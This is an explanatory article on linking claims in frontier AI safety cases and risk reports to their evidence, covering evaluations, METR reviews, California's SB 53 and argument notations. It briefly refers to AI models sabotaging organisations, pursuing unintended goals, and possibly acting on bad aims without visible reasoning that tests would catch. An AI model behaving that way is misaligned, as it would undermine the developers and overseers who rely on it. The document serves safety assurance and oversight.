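# Traceability links from AI safety claims to underlying evidence

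## Safety claims, evidence and the people who check them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents in which they conclude that a model is safe enough to use. Such a conclusion rests on tests of the model, the protections around it and a good deal of judgement. A traceability link is an explicit pointer from a statement in one of these documents to the specific evidence and assumptions behind it. Readers can use these links to follow the reasoning back from the conclusion and look for weak steps. The nuclear and aviation industries have used structured safety arguments for decades, and several AI companies and public bodies now want something similar for AI.

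### Developers, evaluations and thresholds

A frontier AI developer designs and trains complete AI systems at or near the limit of what current systems can do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to a handful of private companies and excludes firms that only build products on another company's model. Like the companies' own policies, the paper concentrates on catastrophic risk, which it defines as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

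Developers learn what a model can do through evaluations, which are structured tests of its abilities and tendencies. A hacking evaluation might count how many practice break-ins the model completes. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability. A model that fails at first may succeed when testers let it reason step by step or keep the best of many tries. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, includes on its policy page an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models' abilities.

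METR is an independent organisation that tests AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' published plans for measuring and reducing severe risks. Nine of the plans contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model past that point until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

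Anthropic now relies less on fixed thresholds to settle safety questions. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold, and acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment. In February 2026 Anthropic had already written that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research took more subjective judgement than it would like. As developers rely more on judgement and less on scores, readers learn less from a table of scores and depend more on the developer showing its reasoning.

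### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the third version of the company's policy, and Anthropic expected to issue a new one every three to six months. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each model, which assesses, among other things, the model's potentially dangerous abilities. The February report covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, and considers their safeguards together with their abilities. It also gives an overall rating for each of four dangers. Anthropic rated the danger of sabotage, in which a model tampers with the systems or decisions of an organisation that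 relies on it, "very low but not negligible", and rated help with novel chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

Ratings like these are hard to check by themselves. Two careful people could read the same test results and reach different ratings, and they would struggle to see where their reasoning differed unless the developer had written down the steps from results to rating.

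### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a developer's "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The quoted wording comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes this definition as its starting point. The environment matters for AI because an argument that holds for a model behind a monitored online service may fail for the same model offered as a free download.

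Safety cases emerged in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries. Buhl and colleagues trace them to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. A developer who writes a safety case must start by presuming that the system is unsafe, then persuade the reviewer otherwise. The developer must explain why the information provided gives enough assurance, so a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practice is not sufficient.

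Suppose, as a small example, that a developer wants to offer a modest model, M, to the public and must first argue that M will not make serious hacking attacks easier.

- The claim is that M cannot break into a well-defended company network unless an expert directs it. A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that the conclusion depends on.
- The evidence is a test. The developer set M 40 practice break-ins, of which 32 needed a single step and 8 needed a long series of steps. M completed 19 of the short ones and none of the long ones.
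- The argument step is the stated reason why this evidence supports the claim. Here the reason is that a real attack on a defended network takes many steps in sequence, so a model that fails every long exercise would fail at a real attack too.
- The assumptions are things the argument takes as true without giving evidence for them. This one assumes that the testers brought out M's full ability, that the public will get the version they tested, and that nobody will soon build tools that make M much better at hacking.

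Each part can fail while the others hold. The testers might have miscounted, which is a fault in the evidence. They might have counted correctly but used long exercises that were harder than most real networks, in which case the argument step is wrong. Or the developer might release a later version of M, which would make an assumption false even though the test and the reasoning were originally sound.

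Assumptions about the future need particular care because a safety case can go out of date without anyone making a mistake. Buhl and colleagues allow for one year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software in their sketch of a safety case. Once that allowance has run out, the developer must write a new case.

For the most advanced models, all this is still partly an ambition. AISI wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more capable than those of the time. It proposed safety case sketches instead, which are partial or hypothetical cases written to show what a full one would need. A later article by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, listed open problems as basic as how to word the top-level claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins,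 Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

### What a traceability link adds

Suppose the developer of M publishes only that M completed 19 of 40 practice break-ins. A reader cannot tell whether 19 is reassuring, or whether the result influenced the decision to release M.

A traceability link connects the claim about company networks to an evidence record, which lists what the developer tested, on which model version, how, when and with what result. Here the record shows that the developer ran the 8 long exercises on the third build of M on 4 March, with 20 attempts at each, and that M completed none. The claim also links to the three assumptions. A reader who knows that the public received the fifth build can now see that the developer tested an earlier one, but could not tell this from the total of 19 alone.

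The link also shows which results the claim depends on. The claim concerns long attacks, so it would stand even if M had completed all 32 short exercises, but a single success on a long exercise would put it in serious doubt. The 8 long exercises are therefore load-bearing evidence, meaning evidence whose reversal would change the conclusion. A reviewer with only one day should use it to check those 8 exercises.

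### Finding the evidence and judging it

A traceability link helps readers find the evidence behind a safety claim. It helps only indirectly with judging whether that evidence is true and sufficient for the claim, by showing critics where to look. For example, a developer could write a flawless evidence record for a test that was far too easy.

Anthropic's February report has run into trouble more than once over whether its evidence supports its claims. The company argued that the risk from automated research was very low, citing among other things a survey about use of the model. METR could see that the argument relied on this survey, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the survey gave little evidence about overall risk. The review objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited METR's earlier research on how hard it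 is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In METR's view, the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey answers may be accurate, but METR disputes the inference from them to a very low risk.

In the other case, Anthropic in February listed real-time classifiers, automatic filters that screen conversations as they happen, among its defences against help with chemical and biological weapons. Six months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that such filters had been off for eleven months in exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report and downgraded its February verdict. A reader of the February list could easily have found the filters but would still have overestimated the protection they gave.

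### Safety documents in late 2026

Anthropic has published risk reports since a pilot in 2025. Some cover a single model. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic judged the overall risk from its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models". Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models more broadly. The section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, contains eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts is very unlikely. Four smaller claims support it, including one based on experience with earlier models and another based on the company's tests of current ones. Claim 7 is that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could occur, a premise that a less explicit argument would leave unstated.

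Numbering the claims provides part of a traceability link by showing which smaller claims support a larger one. Pointers from the smallest claims to particular tests and data provide the rest.

Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels, the abilities at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. According to METR, version 3.0 has three sets of these levels, covering misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. The framework included safety cases early on. In 2024 AISI noted that one of the framework's levels of protection for deployment was a "safety case with red team validation", a red team being a group that tries to break the safeguards. That safety case is a condition on deployment, whereas Anthropic writes its risk reports for publication.

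OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. In its guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

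According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, discovering a new problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a security flaw, must trigger a plan to pause all affected training runs. This guideline would be hard to follow without traceability links, because somebody has to know which safety cases relied on the faulty part.

### Four kinds of reader

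Developers do not show everyone the same evidence. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) gives two reasons for redacting information from the public version of a document. The information might directly help people misuse a model, or it might be commercially sensitive without enough public benefit to justify revealing it.

The developer's own staff see the most evidence. For the pilot report, Anthropic gave its technical employees, including an internal group called the Stress-Testing Team, access to all the redacted text. Staff may be able to open the logs, rerun a test or question the person who ran it, but they work for the company whose models they are judging. According to 卜, OpenAI addresses this by having another member of staff write a dissent report on each safety case, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the training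 run.

An external reviewer is a person or body outside the developer that sees some non-public evidence and reports on it. METR was the external reviewer for the pilot report. It received the redacted text, and Anthropic also asked it whether the redactions were appropriate. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request external reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. How much a reviewer sees still depends largely on the developer. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Huo Jingnan contrasted a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside researchers "employee level" access with a pilot programme that appeared much more restrictive.

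Everyone else is a public reader, who has only the published documents. Some public readers are experts, such as academics or engineers at other companies, who can check the arithmetic, compare one report with the next and judge whether a claim follows from the published evidence. If the developer has released the model, they can also run tests on it. But even experts cannot judge whether redacted evidence is sound. The contents list of Anthropic's February report, for example, includes an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]".

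The general public has the same documents, but few people will read all of a report of more than 100 pages, and fewer could judge whether a test of hacking ability was hard enough. Most will learn of the report from a rating in a news story. They depend on other readers to check the evidence, and they can use a reviewer's published disagreement, such as METR's over the February report, without technical training.

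## What each conclusion should point to

A standard for safety documents must specify what each claim should link to, how detailed the links should be, which readers they should serve, and how to handle evidence that a developer will not publish. Researchers and reviewers have proposed several answers since 2024, and California has put a partial one into law. The proposals differ most over how many claims need a link.

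### Tests, assumptions and decision rules

The October 2024 paper by Buhl and colleagues is a good starting point. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

Objectives are the requirements that a system must meet to count as safe enough. In the paper's sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more is at least one in ten million. In the arguments, the developer breaks the objective into smaller claims, explains why the evidence supports them, and states how confident it is in each. The evidence includes how the developer produced each result, so the entry for an evaluation would contain the method, the results and the script that ran the test.

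Scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds. It describes the system, who will have access to it, how long the case remains valid and which later changes would require a new one. Buhl and colleagues also put assumptions here, such as that a safeguard will withstand attempts to bypass it.

Readers following links may miss assumptions that appear only in a general statement of scope. For example, the developer of model M in the previous section assumed that the public would receive the version it had tested. A reader who starts from the claim about company networks may never find that assumption if it is stated only there. A standard based on the four components should therefore also call for a link from each claim to the assumptions it depends on.

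Buhl and colleagues have three readers in mind: a reviewer inside or outside the company, the senior managers who decide on release, and possibly a regulator. The reviewer judges whether the evidence is relevant and strong, and repeats some of the tests.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, ask for more at each link. Most of them work at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. They reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured arguments and found three common gaps:

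- Many claims took the form "no worse than the existing system" without saying how safe the existing system was, or how much worse would be too much.
- Many safety cases did not say how good the evidence had to be, or did not link it consistently to claims.
- At most a tenth of the studies connected claims with monitoring after release.

One reusable template extends earlier ones, such as a template for arguing that a model lacks hacking ability. For each chain from claim to evidence, it requires the developer to state any threshold or comparison the chain relies on, the quality criteria for the evidence, and the events that would require a new check. The quality criteria include whether the evidence is recent, independent and reproducible.

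Lee and colleagues tried the template on a system for scoring bids for government contracts, in which an AI model replaces one of two human reviewers. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the claim is only that the new arrangement is at least as reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, the average inconsistency was 3.0% between two humans and 2.8% between a human and the AI model. The researchers had set a tolerance of 5%.

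It is unclear what the 5% limit applies to. In one passage it limits the difference between the two arrangements, which was minus 0.2 percentage points. In another, the researchers compare it with the 2.8% rate itself. An AI arrangement with 8% inconsistency would pass if the limit applies to the difference but fail if it applies to the rate. A developer who links a claim to a decision rule needs to state which quantity the rule limits.

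### From a possible harm to the training data

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2025) argue for tracing a risk of harm to safety requirements, then to the measures used in testing, and finally to the training and test data. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and the approach covers ethical questions and the wider system around a model as well as the model itself.

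One of their examples is a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suddenly changing the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. The researchers changed the model's inputs and added a penalty for large changes to its training. The retrained model recommended a large change in 8% of cases. A reader can follow this chain from the danger to the patient, through the limit on dose changes, to the training penalty and the new result, and can see that the model still recommends large changes more often than clinicians make them.

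The York approach also links to reasons for trusting the argument itself. If a team argues that it has controlled every hazard on a list, a marker beside the list in the argument diagram links to a separate account of how the team drew up, reviewed and updated the list. Without that account, a reader could check every control and still not know whether the list omitted a hazard.

Habli and colleagues write for an unusually wide readership, including regulators, engineers, lawyers, users and the general public. Where openness conflicts with another value, such as privacy, they want the developer to justify the trade-off and let others challenge it.

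Their chain works best when a system has a definite use. A sepsis model has known patients and dangers, so engineers can turn a danger into a numerical requirement. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer would struggle to connect a harm such as a network break-in with particular training data. Habli and colleagues accept that designing for safety from the start is perhaps one of the hardest aims for frontier models. They would first test these models for dangerous abilities, then assess the risk of harm as soon as someone chooses a particular use.

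### How finely to report a single test

A standard can also apply to individual tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 items that a developer should report about its benchmarks for chemical and biological abilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and wrote the standard for outside experts who want to judge a test from the published report. Each item earns a full point, half a point or nothing.

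Many of the items describe the test, such as the number of questions and who marked the answers. Others connect the test with the conclusion:

- The developer names the dangerous ability that the test measures and the kind of attacker it concerns.
- It states which scores would indicate that the ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before running the test.
- It says whether it tested the version that it released. If it tested only other versions, it estimates the difference in ability.
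- It explains how much each test contributed to the overall conclusion.
- It states what results would have changed the conclusion, and whether it registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible outside body.

McCaslin and colleagues give an example of the item on scores. A developer decides in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence that the model cannot troubleshoot laboratory work at expert level, because novices with a science degree score 60%. A higher score would be weak evidence that the model has this ability, and the developer would need to run more tests. The public can then see what the score means. In the case of M, the item on versions would have revealed that the tested build differed from the released one.

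STREAM gives no credit for information that appears only in another document. If a benchmark's designers published human scores in their own paper, the developer must repeat those scores in its report. This makes the report longer, but readers do not have to follow links to papers that may describe a different version of the test.

The standard grades reporting and does not grade safety, so a clear account of a badly designed test could earn full marks.

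### Evidence that would change the conclusion

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to make clearer which evidence was "critical" to its main claims. Anthropic had supported these claims with several kinds of evidence without saying which mattered most. For example, it cited evaluation results, informal early tests and the model's similarity to earlier ones to support its claim that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks. METR classed the problem as minor and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

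Meeting this request takes little work, since the developer only has to rank evidence it has already collected. The ranking also helps external reviewers and public readers know where to look first.

However, a developer that considers each result by itself can miss evidence that matters only in combination. In another of the STREAM examples, a developer agrees to raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met:

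- The model scores above the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
- Internal testers find a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel want stricter safeguards.

If the model meets two of these conditions, meeting any one of the other three would raise the rating, so the evidence on each of those three is load-bearing. If the model meets none, no single result could raise the rating, so by the strict definition none of the evidence is load-bearing, even though the rating depends entirely on it. A standard that adopts METR's request should therefore also include a request to identify the groups of results that would together change the conclusion.

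### When the developer withholds the evidence

Under STREAM, a developer loses no marks for leaving sensitive details out of its report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. The developer must confirm in the report that it did so, and the independent body must provide a statement about the material.

The standard also shows how to redact without removing everything useful. One sample test question, about modifying a pathogen, omits the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but includes the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty, which is in the 54th percentile. Public readers can learn how demanding the test is without learning anything dangerous.

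A link cannot always lead to evidence that the public can check. In one sample conclusion, the developer lists unreported internal tests of 12 threat scenarios as "important evidence" for keeping the risk rating unchanged, but cannot describe the tests because the details might help an attacker.

Buhl and colleagues expect that some safety cases will not be fully public, so they suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions or let others audit their work. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited reviewers verify that the evidence is authentic. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted information that mattered to METR's assessment. Such a summary at least shows the public what kind of evidence is missing.

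*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) suggests that auditors score a public document from 0 to 4 in each of eight categories and separately rate confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low. They can give partial credit for redacted material if the developer explains what it has withheld and why, but little or none for material the developer never mentions. With a single score, a carefully organised report could look strong even if nobody outside the company had seen its main evidence.

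### What California's law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes the bill as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States.

The law requires two main kinds of public document. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, they may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, and summarises the catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role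 of any outside evaluators.

None of these duties requires a developer to link each claim to its evidence. The developer of M could report that it had assessed the model's hacking ability, found the risk low and used no outside evaluators. That would cover the items on the list without mentioning the 8 long exercises, the build that the developer tested or the assumptions behind the finding. The law requires a summary of the results, but the developer does not have to show how they led to the conclusion.

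The public gets even less on models that a company uses only internally. According to the legislature's digest of the bill, as posted by Plural Policy, large developers send summaries of their assessments of these models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered internal models publicly, which went further than the law requires.

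California could still ask companies for more detail in their published frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to disclose the evidence behind their practices while government bodies verify their claims. It lists the frameworks' level of detail among the choices the state makes as it implements the law. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks, so other states may follow California's choice.

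The table sets the law beside the proposals.

| Proposal | What a claim links to | Level of detail | Main readers | If the developer withholds evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four components (Buhl and colleagues) | Objectives, smaller claims and evidence, with assumptions listed under scope | Every claim in the argument | Reviewers, senior managers, regulators | Regulators explain how they review safety cases |
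| BIG argument (Habli and colleagues) | Harms, safety requirements, measures, training and test data | Each hazard, down to the data | Regulators, engineers, other professionals, users and the public | The developer justifies any trade-off against openness |
| Reusable template (Lee and colleagues) | Thresholds or comparisons, evidence with quality criteria, triggers for a new check | Each chain from claim to evidence | Developers, regulators, auditors | Government or accredited reviewers verify it |
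| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Threat, test method, model version, meaning of scores, results that would change the conclusion | Each chemical or biological benchmark | Outside experts | An independent body sees it and provides a statement |
| Critical evidence (METR) | Evidence that would change the conclusion if it came out differently | Main claims | External reviewers and public readers | The developer summarises redactions that matter |
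| SB 53 (Future of Privacy Forum) | No claim-level link; summaries of assessments and results | Each model | The public, and a state office for internal models | The developer may redact its framework |

### Every claim, or only the load-bearing ones

The strongest reason to link every claim to its evidence is that readers can then see which claims have none. If a developer links only its important claims, readers cannot tell whether it left a claim unlinked because it thought the claim minor or because it had no evidence.

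Full linking also holds up better if some of the evidence later proves faulty. Suppose M's developer supported its claim with the 8 long exercises and with a security expert who spent a week trying to use M for an attack and failed. Either would have been enough alone, so neither was load-bearing, and a developer that linked only load-bearing evidence might have kept a poor record of the expert's week. If staff then discover a fault in the exercises, the claim depends entirely on the expert's work, which may be too poorly recorded to check.

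Documenting this evidence takes considerable work. Under STREAM, 18 items apply to each benchmark that has open-ended answers and a human comparison group, and another five apply once to the whole report. Ten such benchmarks would need up to 185 answers, although the developer could give some of them once for several tests. Many of the answers need updating for each new model. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a developer who has run a rigorous test already has the information, and when they wrote sample answers, a few sentences were often enough. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard, partly to learn which items are hard to implement. Buhl and colleagues expect templates to reduce the work of documentation. Even so, companies often write these reports quickly, around a commercial release,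 and documenting minor claims leaves staff less time for testing.

Too many links can also hide the important ones. Habli and colleagues warn that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan drew attention to this danger. A reviewer who faces 185 entries needs to know where to begin, so STREAM ranks the evidence. In its sample conclusion, the developer cites four studies, labeled "primary", "important", "supporting" and "minor", which shows the reader what to check first without leaving any out.

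A more serious weakness of selective linking is that the document's author decides what counts as load-bearing. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to mark its strongest evidence and treat a doubtful premise as background. An honest author can also treat a doubtful premise as background, because authors are unlikely to flag a premise they have not thought to question. METR's main disagreement with the pilot report was over whether Opus 4 could pursue bad aims by a kind of instinct, without reasoning that the tests would reveal.

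Outsiders can reduce this problem. If a developer tells an outside body in advance which results would change its conclusion, it cannot quietly redefine them afterwards. A reviewer can also list the assumptions it expects the conclusion to depend on. METR sent Anthropic such a checklist near the start of its review and asked the company to confirm the assumptions. A public reader cannot demand these answers, so the protection depends on a reviewer or regulator doing so.

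The best rule is probably to link every claim, but to ask for much more detail on the load-bearing ones. An ordinary claim would need only a short pointer to its evidence, or the word "assumed". A load-bearing claim would need a full evidence record, its assumptions, the decision rule, and the results that would overturn it, alone or together. Reviewers could ask for the same detail on any claim they thought the developer had ranked too low. They should also check a few low-ranked claims at random, because a developer that expects these checks has less to gain from ranking a weak premise low.

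## Writing a chain from conclusion to evidence

A developer can link every claim to its evidence by starting with the conclusion and working down. Safety engineers have used this method since the 1990s, usually drawing the result as a diagram of boxes and arrows. The diagram is optional, but working in this order is useful because gaps show up at each stage, while they are still easy to fix.

### From the conclusion down

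The developer first writes down the conclusion and its scope. A reviewer can't check "M is safe" because it leaves out who will use M, how, and which version they will get. A much better conclusion is "Offering the fifth build of M through our monitored online service does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk." *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from an engineering body called the Safety-Critical Systems Club, gives detailed advice on wording. Under the standard, authors should define words such as "appropriate" and "normal" in terms that somebody can verify. They may leave "safe" undefined in the top claim, because the whole argument below explains what it means.

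Next, the developer splits the conclusion into smaller claims that are easier to support. Each statement should contain only one claim. If the developer writes that M "cannot find or exploit weaknesses in software", a reader cannot tell which half a test supports.

For every split, the developer writes an argument step explaining why the smaller claims would be enough to establish the larger one. SCSC compares this to writing "divide both sides by y" between two lines of algebra. The reader can follow the working and check it.

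Once a claim is specific enough for a test to settle, the developer attaches an evidence record. This lowest claim should state only what the evidence shows, such as "M solved 11 of the 50 challenges". The broader claim "M is poor at hacking" needs an argument step connecting it to that result.

Assumptions belong beside the claim or argument step that depends on them. The developer also records each step's defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence offered for it is genuine. People writing safety cases usually want to finish them, so they tend to notice support and overlook problems. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, tries to counter this confirmation bias with a method in which they look for ways the system may not be safe.

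In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggest ranking a long list of defeaters by how much each doubt would lower confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. They also want people from outside the company to look for defeaters.

Sometimes the developer reaches the bottom of the chain and finds that the evidence does not cover the claim. If nobody can find better evidence, SCSC advises weakening the lowest claim until the evidence supports it, then working back up and rewording every claim that relied on the stronger version. The conclusion may end up weaker than the developer wanted.

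Many AI developers will instead start with test results and no written argument. They can state what each result shows and then look for larger claims that these statements support together. SCSC recommends this approach only to experienced authors. An author can easily choose claims to suit the existing tests, so after adding each larger claim, the author should check which parts of it no test covers.

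### Two notations

Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. According to Feakins and colleagues, evidence from 2014 indicated that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. It has six main elements:

- A goal is a claim, written in a rectangle.
- A strategy, in a parallelogram, describes how smaller goals support a larger one.
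- A solution, in a circle, is a reference to an item of evidence.
- A context gives the scope of a claim or defines its terms.
- An assumption, in an oval marked A, is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.
- A justification, in an oval marked J, gives the author's reason for choosing a claim or strategy.

Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads connect a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. An author may not draw a loop, because a claim would then support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished, so a developer can publish an incomplete argument without hiding the gap.

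A strategy only describes the reasoning, so the argument should still hold if you delete every strategy from the diagram. SCSC warns that authors often put a claim in a strategy by mistake. Nobody then supplies evidence for the claim, because evidence attaches to goals.

The 2021 version of the standard also has symbols for disagreement. A critic can draw a dashed arrow from counter-evidence to any element or to any other arrow, and a cross marks whatever the challenge defeats. For example, if M's long exercises were harder than most real networks, the test result is still sound, so the critic should challenge the arrow from the result to the claim rather than the result.

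Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has only three elements. Adelard developed the notation, and in its guide, *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, an argument describes the approach to supporting a claim, and evidence is a reference to a report or other document. Any definitions and limits of scope go into the text of the claim.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE for a safety case about hacking because newcomers find it easier to read. It uses two kinds of argument. A decomposition breaks a claim into parts, and relies on the parts being complete. A substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, for example by treating a set of test problems as a stand-in for real hacking work, and relies on the stand-in being fair. The writer of the safety case states what the argument relies on in a side-claim attached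 to it, and may support the side-claim with evidence or leave it as an assumption.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) summarise Assurance 2.0, a stricter method that also uses claims, arguments and evidence. Each argument has a parent claim, one or more smaller claims and usually a side-claim, and must be one of five kinds.

| Part of the chain | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim |
| Argument step | Strategy, which authors may omit | Argument, which authors may omit |
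| Pointer to the evidence record | Solution | Evidence |
| Scope and definitions | Context | Text within the claim |
| Assumption | Assumption | Side-claim without evidence, in the version by Goemans and colleagues |
| Possible defeat | Dashed arrow from a challenge | Defeater, in the version by Goemans and colleagues |

The choice of notation makes little difference to a reader who wants to find the evidence, because in either one the developer still has to link the evidence element to the evidence itself. *Syntax in YAML*, part of the documentation for a GSN tool, describes an optional web address for every element, so a reader could click on a solution and open the test record.

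### A reason for confidence in each link

A writer who draws an arrow from a claim to a test result is asserting that the result is good enough, but the diagram alone gives no reason to believe this. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, addresses the problem with assurance claim points. These are small, named black marks that the writer places on arrows, and each name leads to a separate argument for trusting that arrow.

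For an arrow from a claim to smaller claims, the author explains why the smaller claims are sufficient. A marker on an arrow to context leads to reasons for thinking that the context is correct and suits the claim, as does the marker that Habli and colleagues put beside a list of hazards, described in the previous section. For an arrow to evidence, the author has to show that the evidence is trustworthy and that it is appropriate for the claim. For example, a well-run test of the wrong skill is trustworthy but not appropriate.

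Hawkins and colleagues want each of these arguments to give positive grounds for confidence, identify what the author still does not know, and explain why the remaining gaps are tolerable. In their example, the safety argument for an insulin pump relies on design documents that a word-processing fault could have corrupted. They accept this gap because nobody has reported such faults and because tests of the finished pump would reveal an error in the documents. They also accept the possibility that patients tamper with the pump, because there are no reports of tampering and the pump's own checks would probably detect it.

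They keep these arguments separate from the main one because mixing the two produces long, rambling safety cases, in which authors include anything that might bear on safety. They concede that a large case may have too many arrows to treat each one fully, and they would start with those that matter most for reducing risk. This fits the rule of giving the most detail to the claims the conclusion depends on most.

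Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a hacking safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. They calculated that 95% confidence in the whole fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each component. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, and 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the fragment would be only about 70%, and a complete safety case has far more than seven components.

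The calculation applies to a chain in which every part is necessary. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim could help, because one might hold when another fails. But Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to justify 99.3% for judgements about the future, such as whether attackers will find new ways to use a model. They think most of the value comes from making the estimates, which can improve the safety case even if nobody trusts the final number.

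### The cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for an inability argument, in which the developer argues that a model could not cause the harm even with no safeguards. Developers of more capable models may instead need to argue that safeguards would stop the model or that it can be trusted not to use its abilities harmfully.

The top level is an objective for the whole system, which the developer splits by type of danger, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. A side-claim covers whether the list is complete and whether several acceptable risks could add up to an unacceptable one. The template does not develop this level. The objective has no numerical limit because the authors thought nobody could reliably connect test scores to a figure such as one catastrophe in ten million years.

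The part they do develop begins with the claim that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They divide this into claims about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel attacks, which would use methods that nobody has seen. Every attack is one or the other by definition, so the side-claim that the two cover everything needs no evidence. The claim for conventional attacks is that the system would not raise attackers to a higher skill level in any realistic setting, and the claim for novel attacks is that the system poses no risk.

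The developer then divides the conventional branch into risk models. A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit software weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. This person might be a data analyst with little or no security knowledge, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to work on the attack.

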